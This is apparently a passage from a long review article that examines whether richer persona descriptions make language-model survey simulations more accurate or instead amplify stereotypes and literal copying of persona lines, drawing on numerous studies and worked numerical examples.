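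They measured the total variation distance between the simulated and human answers to each question, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares choosing each option. With demographics alone, the distance averaged 0.42 over 15 questions, meaning that on average 42% of the simulated people would have to change their answer for the two distributions to match. With the survey answers, the average fell to 0.28, and the distance shrank on 12 of the 15 questions. For people's ratings of their own health, it fell from 0.51 to 0.13.

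The simulated answers also matched individuals better. The correlation between people's actual and simulated answers rose from 0.08 to 0.28 for how likely they thought they were to be working full-time after 63, and from 0.31 to 0.49 for life satisfaction. A conventional statistical model trained on other respondents' answers to the same questions still did better, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.61.

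In this test, the researchers withheld only the question the model had to predict. When the model predicted how people rate their health, it could still see their answers to other health questions. Garzón and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised its scores. To guard against this, they removed SHARE's arithmetic questions from the personas in a second test, which used five questions from a separate Eurobarometer survey on financial literacy. One of the removed questions, about interest on savings, closely resembled a test question.

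The fuller personas still did better on most of the Eurobarometer questions. Simulated people given only demographics did unrealistically well on the financial questions, and adding survey answers made them err somewhat more often, as real people do. Neither kind of persona reproduced how long people thought they could live without their main income. This second test is cleaner than the first but coarser, because it compares simulated people over 50 with a survey of everyone over 18.

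The results of a third test are less favorable than the paper's abstract suggests. Garzón and colleagues tried to replicate an American study of what predicts retirement saving, using personas with an average of 465 answers from the US General Social Survey. The numbers below are standardized regression coefficients, which measure how strongly each factor is associated with saving when the others are held constant.

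| | Real people | Seven demographics | Full survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial knowledge | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Focus on the future | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Risk tolerance | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Risk tolerance × focus on the future | 0.13 | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| All three multiplied together | −0.19 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| Share of variation explained | 59% | 81% | 85% |

According to the abstract, only the fuller personas reproduced the interaction among the three factors. Their interaction was statistically significant and had the right sign, but it was about half the size of the human one. They also got the sign of the interaction between risk and future focus wrong, and the demographic personas were closer to the human results on all three main effects. Both kinds of persona made saving far more predictable than it is among real people.

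### Choosing attributes for the question

If only relevant details help, whoever writes the persona has to identify them. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* compares several ways of choosing the five attributes in each persona, using twenty test questions per survey. Two are statistical, such as taking the five survey answers that correlate most strongly with answers to the test question. In two others, the language model picks the attributes after reading the question texts.

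The statistical methods did better, and simple correlation did best. The models were also inconsistent in their choices. When the researchers repeated the selection many times, Llama-3.3-70B picked its most frequent choice of attribute for a question in only about 58% of runs on average, and the smallest models did so in about 15%. So a model may use a relevant detail well without being able to identify it beforehand.

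On questions where nearly everyone agrees, such as whether stealing can be justified, attributes chosen from data seem to have moved some answers away from a good default. The study also didn't compare these attributes with five random ones or with the full set. It provides good evidence about which details to include, but none about how many.

In two earlier studies that the paper reviews, richer profiles gave better results. Xie and colleagues (2026) found that simulated survey data became more realistic with more attributes. Park and colleagues (2026) predicted best from long interviews, nearly as well from structured survey answers, and much worse from age, gender, race and political ideology alone.

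### Longer profiles and a claimed scaling law

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim for detail in the subtitle of *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, where they write that a more detailed and realistic profile "is all you need". They had DeepSeek-V3 take a 120-item personality test as 600 different people, plotted the average of each Big Five trait (neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness) against age, and measured how far these curves lay from the human ones.

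| Personas | Distance from human curves |
|---|---|
| Census attributes that the model expanded into profiles | 70.25 |
| The same profiles, with an instruction not to seem perfect | 63.45 |
| Life stories of at least 2,000 words that the model wrote as a novelist | 51.21 |
| Fictional characters taken from Wikidata | 23.75 |

The study uses a real human target, and the improvement is large. But a scaling law normally relates performance to a measured quantity, such as the amount of training data. This study compares four conditions on one model and doesn't measure the amount of detail in any of them. The second step kept the same personas and changed only the instruction for answering. The last step, which brought the largest improvement, replaced invented people with characters by human authors, so it changed who the personas were as well as how much text described them. The traits also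 didn't all improve together. The distance for extraversion grew from 21 to 31 over the first three conditions, then fell to 14.

Bai and colleagues also cut five profiles down to a line or two, such as "You are a 23-year-old woman", and gave each version the test 300 times. The full profiles produced more consistent scores and made the five personas easier to tell apart. Both properties are useful in a fictional character, but they don't show that the answers are accurate, since a model could give the same wrong answer every time.

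### Prompts that ask for a single value

Two further studies show that models respond strongly to explicit values, though neither compares a persona's answers with those of people who hold the same values.

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, wrote ten prompts, one for each of Schwartz's basic values. The prompt for power tells the model to imagine being someone who "greatly values power" and cares about status and control over others. Seven open models answered the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire 100 times under each prompt. The researchers computed how strongly each pair of values correlated across the simulated people and mapped the ten values, placing strongly correlated ones close together. They shifted, rotated and resized this map to fit a human one and scored the remaining mismatch.

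The scores averaged about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect fit. The paper calls them correlations, but they measure the similarity of two maps. They were highest, at 0.83, when the researchers mixed the ten value personas in the proportions found among people and used the model without any value prompt to represent the 53% of people who have no dominant value. The scores were slightly lower when everyone was given a dominant value.

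Yehudai and colleagues also checked whether the values went with the same behavior as in published human studies. The agreement ranged from 0.78 for a game about giving money to charity to 0.39 for a questionnaire on helping others. A high score means that the simulated values relate to each other as human values do, for instance that people who prize power tend to care less about universalism. It doesn't show that simulated people hold their values as strongly as real people do. The correlations could be just as high if every simulated person held their dominant value twice as strongly.

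Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, had a 13-billion-parameter model continue 1,000 everyday dialogues. One prompt asked only for a short response, and the other asked for a short response in line with a named value. A second program then judged whether the value was present before and after the model's reply. The score for each value is

*S* = gains + retentions − losses − ½ × (cases where the value was absent both times)

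rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For self-direction, the value prompt led to 550 gains, 292 retentions, 18 losses and 140 absences, so *S* = 550 + 292 − 18 − 70 = 754, which rescales to 0.85. The plain prompt scored 0.39. Averaged over the ten values, naming the value raised the score from 0.57 to 0.83.

A reply counts as a success here if a classifier finds the requested value in the text, and that classifier is often wrong (its F1 score was 0.66, where 1 is perfect). The replies aren't compared with human answers, so this measure can't detect overshoot, and a caricature of self-direction would count as a full success.

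### How these designs differ from the unfavorable ones

| Study | Source of the detail | Bearing on the test questions | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abels and colleagues | Real people's survey answers | General values | Matching country averages |
| Garzón and colleagues | Real people's survey answers | Many related answers | Matching groups and individuals |
| *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* | Real people's survey answers | Chosen for each question | Matching the whole sample's distribution |
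| Bai and colleagues | A model, then human authors | Life stories and character | Matching average traits by age |
| Yehudai and colleagues | Psychologists' definitions | The value being measured | Matching human correlations |
| Abbo and Belpaeme | The name of a value | The value being measured | Expressing the value |
| Taday Morocho and colleagues | Real people's attributes | Mostly demographics | Matching individuals |
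| *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (brand posts) | A model or marketing experts | Ideal customers | Predicting audience engagement |
| Kuric and colleagues (clicks) | Sample data, with some gaps filled from the general population | Little | Matching the distribution of clicks |

The source of the detail matters. Bai and colleagues warn that when a model writes the profile, its biases enter twice, first in the profile and again when it answers as the person described. Their model-written life stories stayed more than twice as far from the human curves as the human-written characters did. But the source can't be the whole explanation, because Taday Morocho and colleagues took their attributes from real respondents and still found no clear gain.

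The relevance of the added details separates the two groups of studies better. The unfavorable tests mostly added age, education, occupation or personality to questions that these traits have little influence on, while the favorable ones added values or answers to related questions. Abels and colleagues provide the most direct support, because their value personas did better than demographic ones on the same questions and countries. But relevant details can also reveal the answer, so a good score is weaker evidence of the model's knowledge of people the more closely those details resemble the test question.

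How good a persona looks also depends on whether a study measures country averages or individual answers. In a country average, errors that make one simulated person too strict and another too permissive cancel out, whereas a score for matching individuals counts both. Averaging doesn't explain all the gains, because Garzón and colleagues found gains for individuals. But Abels and colleagues make no claim about individuals, and Suchecki and Florès, who also put values into their personas, found only weak correlations with individual people's answers. The average for simulated Ghanaians can therefore be right even if they answer quite differently from the people they are based on.

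## The case that detail amplifies the model's priors

On the amplification account, a persona works mainly by calling up what the model has learned to associate with the kind of person each phrase describes. "School cook", "small town" and "Mass every Sunday" contain no opinion about divorce, but all three suggest the same kind of woman, and each makes the model more likely to answer as such women are reputed to. Marta's answer therefore keeps falling as her description grows, even if the extra facts hardly change what real women like her think. A defender of this account can accept that Abels and colleagues' value personas worked, but point out that they worked better when hedging limited the model's wider inferences.

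The account also covers cases with nothing to copy, such as Llama's extreme indulgence score when it answered as a French person. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) gives a similar example from the US General Social Survey. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% of the variation in models' answers.

### Why unusual traits come to stand for a group

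*Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) presents a theory of how people form exaggerated expectations of groups, which researchers have applied to language models. The theory is based on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's representativeness heuristic. A trait is representative of a group if it is more common there than in a comparison group, even if it is rare in both. For example, only about 17% of Florida's residents are elderly, and far more are between 19 and 44, but people think of Floridians as old because the elderly share is higher than in the rest of the United States.

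For a trait or answer *t*, a group *G* and a comparison group −*G*, representativeness is the ratio

R(*t*) = P(*t* | *G*) / P(*t* | −*G*)

The theory says that people overweight traits with a high ratio. In one version, the share of the group that they believe to have trait *t* is

P_stereotype(*t* | *G*) = P(*t* | *G*) × R(*t*)^*θ* / Σ P(*s* | *G*) × R(*s*)^*θ*, summed over all traits *s*

The number *θ* measures how strong the distortion is. At *θ* = 0 the belief is accurate.

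Suppose that churchgoers and other adults answer the divorce question as follows, and that *θ* = 1. All the frequencies are invented.

| Can divorce be justified? | Churchgoers | Other adults | R for churchgoers | Stereotype of churchgoers | Stereotype of other adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (0) | 30% | 10% | 3 | 60% | 2.5% |
| Sometimes (50) | 50% | 50% | 1 | 33% | 37.5% |
| Always (100) | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 7% | 60% |
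| Average | 45 | 65 | | 23 | 79 |

The stereotype of churchgoers is calculated by multiplying each share by its ratio, which gives 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10, and dividing by the total of 1.50. "Never" becomes the typical churchgoer's answer, although most churchgoers don't give it. The difference between the groups grows from 20 points to 55. The stereotype is right that churchgoers are stricter, which Bordalo and colleagues call its "kernel of truth".

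The theory also predicts that beliefs about a group will change when only the comparison group changes. To test this, Bordalo and colleagues showed 301 people a picture of 25 cartoon girls next to 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds. Thirteen of the girls wore purple T-shirts and twelve wore green. When the boys wore the same colors in the same numbers, 35% of participants wrongly said that green was more common among the girls. When the boys wore blue instead of green, so that only girls wore green, 46% made that mistake.

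A language model could acquire the same distortion from its training text if people write more about what sets a group apart than about what it shares with everyone else.

### How models place Democrats and Republicans

In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) applied the theory to American political parties. They asked six models released in 2023 and 2024 to place Democrats and Republicans on ten policy questions from the American National Election Studies. They compared the models' placements with where Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves and where human respondents had placed the parties. One question is about who should pay for medical care, on a scale from 1 (a government insurance plan) to 7 (private insurance).

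| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters' own positions | 3.10 | 4.90 | 1.80 |
| Human guesses | 2.88 | 5.13 | 2.25 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.30 | 6.90 | 4.60 |

The researchers summarized the exaggeration with a number *γ*, defined by

predicted Republican average = *R* + *γ* × (*R* − *D*)

where *R* and *D* are the two parties' actual averages. For GPT-3.5 on medical care, *γ* is (6.90 − 4.90) / 1.80, or 1.11. Over the ten questions, the models averaged between 0.59 and 1.66 and the human guesses 0.44. The human figure owes most to the question on women's rights, where the parties' own averages were only 0.27 apart, so that a modest error produces a very large *γ*. Without that question, the human average falls to about 0.13, while GPT-4's stays near 1.

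The results on moral questions are weaker. Jeoung and colleagues compared the models' answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with those of 716 Democrats and Republicans. Most models exaggerated how much Republicans care about loyalty and authority, but *γ* averaged only 0.02 for Llama-2-70B and was negative for Llama-3-8B. The comparison with human guesses covers only policy, because nobody had asked people to guess the parties' moral answers.

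Part of the gap on policy may arise because the voters placed themselves while the models placed a party, and a party's platform can be more extreme than its voters. But the human guessers also placed the parties, and they exaggerated much less than the models did.

It is less certain that representativeness causes the exaggeration. If it does, predictions should shift more on questions where the extreme answers are more distinctive of one party. Jeoung and colleagues found this shift in most cases, but for Republican policy positions the estimate had the wrong sign in Llama-2-70B and, very slightly, in GPT-4. The estimates also varied widely between questions.

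### When the model writes the detail itself

None of those prompts contained a persona, let alone a detailed one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, did vary the amount of detail, and they got the most dramatic result in this literature. They used six open models to write about a million American personas of four types:

1. Census personas had only an age, sex, race and state, drawn from official data.
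2. Objective personas added facts such as education, income and occupation, which a model picked from fixed lists.
3. Subjective personas added attributes such as political affiliation and leisure preferences, which a model wrote freely.
4. Descriptive personas were free-form portraits that a model wrote from the census line.

The researchers then had models vote as these personas in the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024, with 1,000 personas of each type per state. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted, the census personas came closest to the real 2024 results. The simulated vote moved left as the share of model-written content grew, until every state went Democratic. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the models had probably seen those results in training. It also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another voted, so the persona text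 must cause at least part of the skew.

The personas' tastes moved in the same direction. With more model-written content, they increasingly chose an expensive environmentally friendly car over a cheap ordinary one, the humanities over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. These questions have no human benchmark, so the results show a drift but can't establish that it is an error.

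This is the clearest case of a prior fed back to the model, because the added detail contains no new information about anyone. Given "woman, 34, white, Ohio", the model predicts that she is a liberal who loves her community and adds this to the persona. The next call includes that prediction in the prompt, and the model uses it as if it were a fact.

A perfectly consistent model would not drift in this way. If *c* is the census line and *d* the detail that the model adds, the rules of probability require that

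P(vote | *c*) = Σ P(vote | *c*, *d*) × P(*d* | *c*), summed over all details *d*

If the model wrote each kind of detail as often as its own voting answers imply, the average vote would stay the same. Suppose a model gives a person described only by a census line a 55% chance of voting Democratic, and votes Democratic 95% of the time for liberal profiles and 10% for conservative ones. The average would stay at 55% if about 53% of the profiles were liberal. If the model makes 80% of them liberal, the Democratic share rises to 78%. The drift therefore suggests that models write a more liberal population than the one their votes from bare census lines imply.

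Li and colleagues found that the personas' text became more positive and more subjective as models wrote more of it. Descriptive personas for Florida were full of words like "proud", "family" and "community", and seldom mentioned hardship. The researchers think this cheerful tone helps explain the skew, which is plausible, but they didn't test it by making the same personas gloomier.

The added detail probably amplified the models' default answers rather than their expectations about each group. If it had strengthened what models expect of people in each state, conservative states should have become more conservative. Instead, they all moved left. One model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right, which suggests that the direction depends on the model and not on the people described.

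*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) found that personas with model-written attributes had a similar Democratic skew in all nine states it tested. But when Bai and colleagues had a model write life stories, the added detail brought personality scores closer to the human ones, and they blame bias on too little detail rather than too much. The model's instructions may also matter. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025), a model adapted existing personas to Hong Kong, Germany or the United States, with instructions to keep each person's core traits. Human annotators found possible stereotypes in only 9 of 210 cases. However, they were looking for visible stereotypes and might not notice a population that is slightly too liberal or too cheerful on average.

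Li and colleagues' result provides little evidence about detail that comes from data. When researchers add real respondents' church attendance to personas, the share of personas who go to church comes from the data rather than the model. The model can still make wrong inferences from church attendance, but a simulation could have that error without getting the share wrong, or the reverse.

### Labels, names and conversation histories

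Another line of evidence comes from varying how openly a prompt names a group. If labels call up stereotypes, a prompt that says "a Hispanic woman" should produce more of them than one that says "Ms. Garcia". Lutz and colleagues compared prompt formats by having five models write self-descriptions for 15 combinations of gender and ethnicity. They counted "marked words", which appear significantly more often for a group than for white or male personas. For Black women these included "strength" and "resilience", and for Middle Eastern men "hospitality" and "faith".

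Names produced fewer marked words than explicit labels in all five models. Models also sometimes switched languages in response to labels. When English prompts told Gemma-3-27B to be a Hispanic man or woman, 36.5% of its self-descriptions weren't in English. When the prompts used a surname instead, all of the self-descriptions were in English.

This supports the idea that labels trigger stereotypes, but a name is also a weaker clue to ethnicity than an explicit label. A model may write less stereotyped text for Ms. Garcia partly because it is less sure that she is Hispanic. Some surnames common among Black Americans led the models to describe people living in France.

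The interview format is harder to explain this way. It states the group just as openly, in an answer to an interviewer's question, yet it also reduced the number of marked words. So the number of stereotypes depends on the framing as well as on how explicit the label is. In OLMo-2-7B, the model whose survey answers best matched people's, the interview format also reduced the average distance from the human answers, from 0.14 with a direct instruction to 0.12 with the same explicit label. When names were used instead of labels, the distance was 0.14 in every format.

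In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of telling seven models a user's age, gender or ethnicity: an explicit statement or a name, each in the system prompt or the user's message, and a past conversation written by a person or a model. The persona described the user, so the models advised that person instead of answering as them. The models answered 1,666 questions, for instance about salaries, medical symptoms and who was at fault in a quarrel.

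For each cue, the researchers checked 24 combinations of a task and a demographic trait for significant differences between groups.

| Cue | Combinations with significant differences |
|---|---|
| Explicit statement in the user's message | 20 of 24 |
| Past conversation written by a person | 9 of 24 |
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |

Models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users, but only when the prompt stated the user's age. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat an explicitly stated detail as a request for a tailored answer, even when the detail is irrelevant to the question.

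These results are weaker evidence for amplification than they first seem. The largest shifts from the default answer came from names in the user's message and from model-written conversations, while explicit statements mostly increased the differences between groups. Human-written conversations contain far more text than a statement like "I am a woman", yet they produced significant differences less than half as often. If every added phrase strengthened the model's expectation of the user's group, they should have produced them more often. The models probably didn't infer the users' demographics reliably from their writing, in which case the extra text gave them little to amplify.

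### Does the label exaggerate, or the detail?

Most of this evidence shows that models have inaccurate priors, but not that detail amplifies them. When a model places Republicans too far to the right after reading only the word "Republicans", that doesn't show that the error would grow if the prompt also gave a Republican's age, job and hobbies. More facts might correct the error by replacing a vague stereotype with a specific person, as seems to have happened with the value personas.

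The representativeness formula makes mixed predictions about the effect of more detail. In the invented example below, each description fits a more distinctive group than the one before. Other adults still divide 10–50–40 between "never", "sometimes" and "always", and *θ* stays at 1.

| Description | Real answers (never–sometimes–always) | Real average | Stereotyped average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
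| Lives in a small town | 15–50–35 | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Also goes to church | 30–50–20 | 45 | 23 | 22 |
| Also sings in the choir | 40–50–10 | 35 | 13 | 22 |
| Also teaches Sunday school | 60–40–0 | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The error grows at first because distinctive groups have more extreme ratios. It then levels off and shrinks, because the stereotyped answer is already near the end of the scale while the real answer is still moving toward that end. So the theory can explain why some added detail makes answers worse, but it doesn't imply that every further phrase will.

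Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, come closest to testing this with real people's data. They wrote personas based on respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies and had language models rate both major parties from 0 to 100 as those personas. They compared the gap between each persona's ratings of its own party and the opposing one with the gap in the same respondents' ratings. The full personas included demographics, ideology, party, past vote, and lists of what the person loves and hates. The researchers then removed the political statements layer by layer. Their main results are for GPT-4o-mini, with consistent results reported for three other models.

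With the full personas, the gap was 15 points larger than in the survey. Without the love and hate lists, it matched the survey. When the researchers also removed the party and then the vote, it fell below the survey's value. Including the vote and party therefore raised the gap to the survey's value, and including the lists as well raised it too far.

Amplification and copying both predict this result. If a respondent rated something at 10 or below, their persona "hates" it, and if they rated it at 90 or above, their persona "loves" it. The lists could include the parties themselves, so the last details could be strong feelings about what the model then had to rate.

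The same personas also judged whether members of each party were honest, selfish, mean and so on. With the full text, they gave nearly every good trait to their own party and nearly every bad one to the other. Removing the love and hate lists made almost no difference, and the answers became milder only when the party statement was removed too. The survey has no matching questions, so there are no survey answers to compare these with. But the text contained no views on whether Democrats or Republicans are honest, so the models must have relied on their priors about partisans. The party statement alone pushed the answers almost to the limit, which left the lists little to amplify, as the objection suggests.

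Michailidis and colleagues also added "You love soccer" to half of the personas and "You hate soccer" to the other half. This didn't change political polarization when the personas later interacted in a simulated social network, regardless of how many political statements they still had. Extra text alone therefore doesn't strengthen a political expectation. If amplification occurs, it needs details that the model associates with one political side.

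To establish amplification, researchers would have to repeat the party-rating test using true facts about each respondent that suggest a party without expressing any feeling about it, such as owning a gun or living in a big city. The respondents would stay the same as the descriptions grew, so the target would stay fixed. If the gap passed the target and kept widening as researchers added such facts, copying couldn't explain it, because the text would contain no ratings to copy. Tests in which a persona's stated values contradict its group's reputation can also help show whether the model follows the description or its own priors. Measuring the gain before and after each stage of training could show where the extra strength comes from.

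## The case that the model copies the description too literally

On the copying account, a model can get Marta's answer wrong by following an accurate description too closely, even if it has no exaggerated picture of churchgoing Polish women. Her persona text says that the customs of her church matter a great deal to her, and the model applies that sentence to every question. A real woman can mean every word of it and still think her sister was right to divorce.

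If the model copies the description too literally, extra detail should change an answer only when it bears on the question. Marta's age and job should have little effect, while a sentence about marriage should have a large one. That fits Michailidis and colleagues' finding that a line about soccer had no effect on political polarization. Strong wording should also produce extreme answers and hedged wording milder ones, which could partly explain why Abels and colleagues got better results from hedged value sentences.

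### Why a true description can give a wrong answer

Suppose people in a survey say how important following rules is to them, then rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree that obedience is the most important thing for children to learn. In this invented example, 30% of those who call following rules "very important" answer 5 on obedience, 40% answer 4, 15% answer 3, 10% answer 2 and 5% answer 1, for an average of 3.8. A model told to answer as one of these people will choose 5 every time if it treats the two questions as nearly the same.

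| Following rules is ... | People's average on obedience | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| very important | 3.8 | 5 |
| somewhat important | 3.2 | 3 |
| not important | 2.6 | 1 |

The model ranks the groups correctly, and if they are equally large, its overall average of 3.0 is close to the true 3.2. But its top and bottom groups are 4 points apart, compared with only 1.2 points among real people.

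People's averages are closer together for ordinary reasons. One person who values rules is thinking of traffic laws and another of obeying parents. Some want rules for themselves and independence for their children, and some tick the top box for almost every value. If the value and the attitude have a correlation of *r*, the best guess about a person is

expected *z*(attitude) = *r* × *z*(value)

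where *z* is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. In the example, *r* is 0.4. People who call rules very important are 1.22 standard deviations above average on the value, but only 0.49 above average on obedience. A model that copies behaves as if *r* were 1.

### How much of the answer the persona explains

The most detailed evidence comes from Suchecki and Florès, whose 14,000 personas describe 500 European Social Survey respondents from each of 28 countries. Each persona lists 31 attributes: the country, nine facts such as age, education, health and how the person feels about their income, and answers to the 21 Schwartz value items. A typical line reads "Doing what is told and following rules: Like me". No model wrote or paraphrased any of this. The 15 test questions cover trust, politics, immigration, income differences, authority, climate change, religion and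 life satisfaction. The models answered each question in a separate call, so they couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

For people and models alike, the researchers used a regression to predict the answers from the 31 attributes. The share of the variation that it predicts is *R*². A high *R*² doesn't by itself mean that a model exaggerates, because a model that gave every persona the exact human average for its profile would have an *R*² of 1. So they also measured how much variation the persona produces on the human scale:

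explained variance = *R*² × (variance of the model's answers / variance of people's answers)

In the invented example, people's answers have a variance of 1.50, of which 0.24 lies between the three groups, so the explained variance is 0.24 / 1.50 = 0.16. The copying model's answers have a variance of 2.67, all of it due to the persona, and dividing that by people's variance of 1.50 gives 1.78. A model that answered with the exact group averages would score 0.16, the same as people.

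| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R*² | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Explained variance | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |

The persona affects the models' answers much more than it affects people's, which is the over-determination that Suchecki and Florès describe. Yet the models match individuals less well than the profiles allow, so they weight the parts of the persona wrongly.

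The excess is largest on authority and trust. For the statement that obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn, the explained variance is 1.22 in both models and 0.23 in people. The persona alone makes the models' answers vary more than the real respondents' answers vary in total.

Interest in politics is the main exception. Here the persona explains less for the models (0.100 and 0.054) than for people (0.208), because Gemini answered "quite interested" for 80% of personas and GPT-5-mini for 89%. Only 33% of real respondents chose it. None of the 21 value lines is about following politics, so a model that copies the description would have nothing to copy and could well give nearly everyone the same answer.

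Survey error could make people look less predictable than they are, since the same respondent may answer differently next week. Suchecki and Florès calculated that, for a typical question, more than three-quarters of the variation in people's answers would have to be error to close the gap with GPT-5-mini. Even if half of it were error, the persona would still explain more of the variation in GPT-5-mini's answers than in people's on all 15 questions.

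### Which lines the models rely on

A strong persona effect supports the copying account only if it comes from lines in the description that nearly answer the question. Suchecki and Florès divided the explained variance among the 31 attributes with a Shapley decomposition, which adds the attributes to the regression in many orders and averages how much each one contributes.

Personal values account for 37% of the variance that the persona explains in people's answers, 53% in Gemini's and 70% in GPT-5-mini's. The country accounts for 32% in people's answers, but only 14% in Gemini's and 9% in GPT-5-mini's. On several questions, one line about a closely related value dominates. The numbers below are each line's contribution to the explained variance.

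| Question | Persona line | People | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children should learn obedience | Following rules | 0.024 | 0.477 | 0.818 |
| Government should reduce income differences | Equal treatment | 0.013 | 0.175 | 0.230 |
| Personal responsibility for climate change | Caring for nature | 0.054 | 0.251 | 0.402 |
| Worry about climate change | Caring for nature | 0.079 | 0.138 | 0.253 |
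| How religious are you? | Following traditions | 0.108 | 0.141 | 0.185 |

The obedience question closely resembles the invented example. Whether real Europeans follow rules is a weak predictor of what they want children to learn, but it contributes 34 times as much to GPT-5-mini's answers as to theirs. The models exaggerate much less on religion, perhaps because people's attachment to tradition is a good predictor of how religious they are.

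Gemini's results fit the copying account less well. Its demographic and life-situation attributes contribute 3.7 times as much as they do in people, close to the 4.3 times for values. For example, on whether most people try to be fair, the line about how people feel about their household income contributes 0.280 in Gemini and 0.021 in people. "Difficult on present income" contains no view about the fairness of others, so Gemini must have inferred one. GPT-5-mini's results fit the copying account better. Its value lines contribute 4.9 times as much as in people, its demographic lines only 1.4 times as much, and the country less than in people.

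The prompt's layout may explain some of the weight on values. The value lines always came last, directly before the question, and models can give more weight to text in some positions than in others. Suchecki and Florès never varied the order, so nobody knows whether the values would matter as much at the top of the list. The decomposition is also observational. People who value following rules tend to value proper behavior too, and when attributes are correlated, a line's share of the explained variance doesn't prove that the model used that line.

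### Asking again and removing lines

In one of two follow-up experiments on 1,000 of the personas, GPT-5-mini answered every question three times. If its answers were like draws from all the people who share a profile, they would vary about as much as those people's answers do. Instead, the variance between repetitions was 0.098, about an eighth of the 0.808 that the persona leaves unexplained among real people. Two answers to the same prompt were identical 70.5% of the time.

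The other experiment directly tested whether the answers depend on the lines the decomposition picked out. For each question, the researchers withheld the three attributes that contributed most to GPT-5-mini's answers. One version of the prompt left out the three lines, and another kept them but replaced the person's answers with "not recorded", so the prompt stayed about the same length.

| Persona | Explained variance |
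|---|---|
| Complete | 0.427 |
| Three lines deleted | 0.230 |
| Three lines marked "not recorded" | 0.219 |

Three lines out of 31 therefore account for about half of the persona's effect. The two versions gave similar results, so the loss isn't due to a shorter prompt. About 53% of individual answers changed when the lines were deleted, compared with 29.5% when the same prompt was repeated.

GPT-5-mini also relied more on the other 28 attributes when the top three were withheld. Those 28 explained 0.184 of the variance with the complete persona and 0.230 without the top three, which made up for about 19% of the loss. In an earlier run that withheld only the most important attribute, the second most important took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

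The average combines two opposite results. On life satisfaction and loyalty to leaders, the persona kept only about 10% of its effect, and the answers bunched together. We would expect this from copying, since the model had lost the text it was following. But on whether to admit immigrants of a different ethnic group, the persona's effect grew to 126% of its original size. Without the country or the lines on equal treatment and understanding different people, GPT-5-mini relied most on how much the person likes trying new things. That trait is not a view on immigration, so the model must have inferred what sort of person likes new things and how that person feels about immigrants.

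Suchecki and Florès suspect that a longer persona mainly gives a model more lines to rely on. They cite Florès's separate analysis of "digital twins", simulated copies of particular people. The twins' accuracy was 0.765 with only demographics and 0.757 when they also had 500 of the person's own earlier answers. Garzón and colleagues got clear gains from people's own survey answers, but many of those answers were closely related to the test questions. Both results make sense if models copy, because 500 answers about other matters contain little to copy.

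### Turning a described trait up and down

A persona can also describe a trait by degree. In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to be an IT professional with a self-direction score of 0.9 and a hedonism score that they varied from 0.2 to 0.6. After a long day of debugging, with chips for lunch and a heavy burger for dinner, this person could go to the gym, have a late meal, go home to sleep or meet friends at a bar. In 100 trials, GPT-4o chose the gym almost every time when hedonism was 0.5 or lower, and 93% of the time when it was 0.6.

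Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model gives too much weight to the dominant value. One could call this literal reading, since the model always follows the larger number, which is always 0.9. A person who came to enjoy pleasure three times as much would probably stay home more often.

But the case is weak evidence for copying. Schwartz defines self-direction as independent thought and choice, and his definition doesn't mention exercise. GPT-4o seems to have treated it as self-discipline, because its sample answer includes the explanation that a workout would restore a sense of control. The scenario also mentions a day of sitting and junk food, which makes the gym a more likely answer. Zhang and colleagues report no trials without value scores, so the gym may be the default answer. They also have no human answers to this scenario, and they describe it as preliminary.

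In their larger experiments, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini simulate real users of Yelp, Reddit and Foursquare, and used a separate tool to infer values from what the simulated users wrote and did. Without extra rounds of reasoning about the user's psychology, the simulated users' values varied 7% more than the real users' values. With two rounds they varied 35% less, and with four rounds 41% less, while the averages moved towards the ends of the scale. The extra rounds add nothing to the description, so copying alone doesn't explain why they made the simulated users more extreme and more alike.

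*When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test that includes human data. In its version of the ultimatum game, a proposer with €40 offers the responder either half or €8. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The researchers tested 17 open models with five descriptions of increasing selfishness. Level 1 includes "You prioritize fairness and cooperation over personal gain", and level 5 includes "You ruthlessly pursue your own interests, often at the expense of others". Each model made 1,000 decisions per level in each role at each of two temperatures.

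When models played the proposer, the share of equal splits fell from 91% at level 1 to 42% at level 3 and 17% at level 5. Among more than 2,000 people in the same role, it fell from 90% in the least selfish group to 34% in the most selfish. The models' drop was 34% larger.

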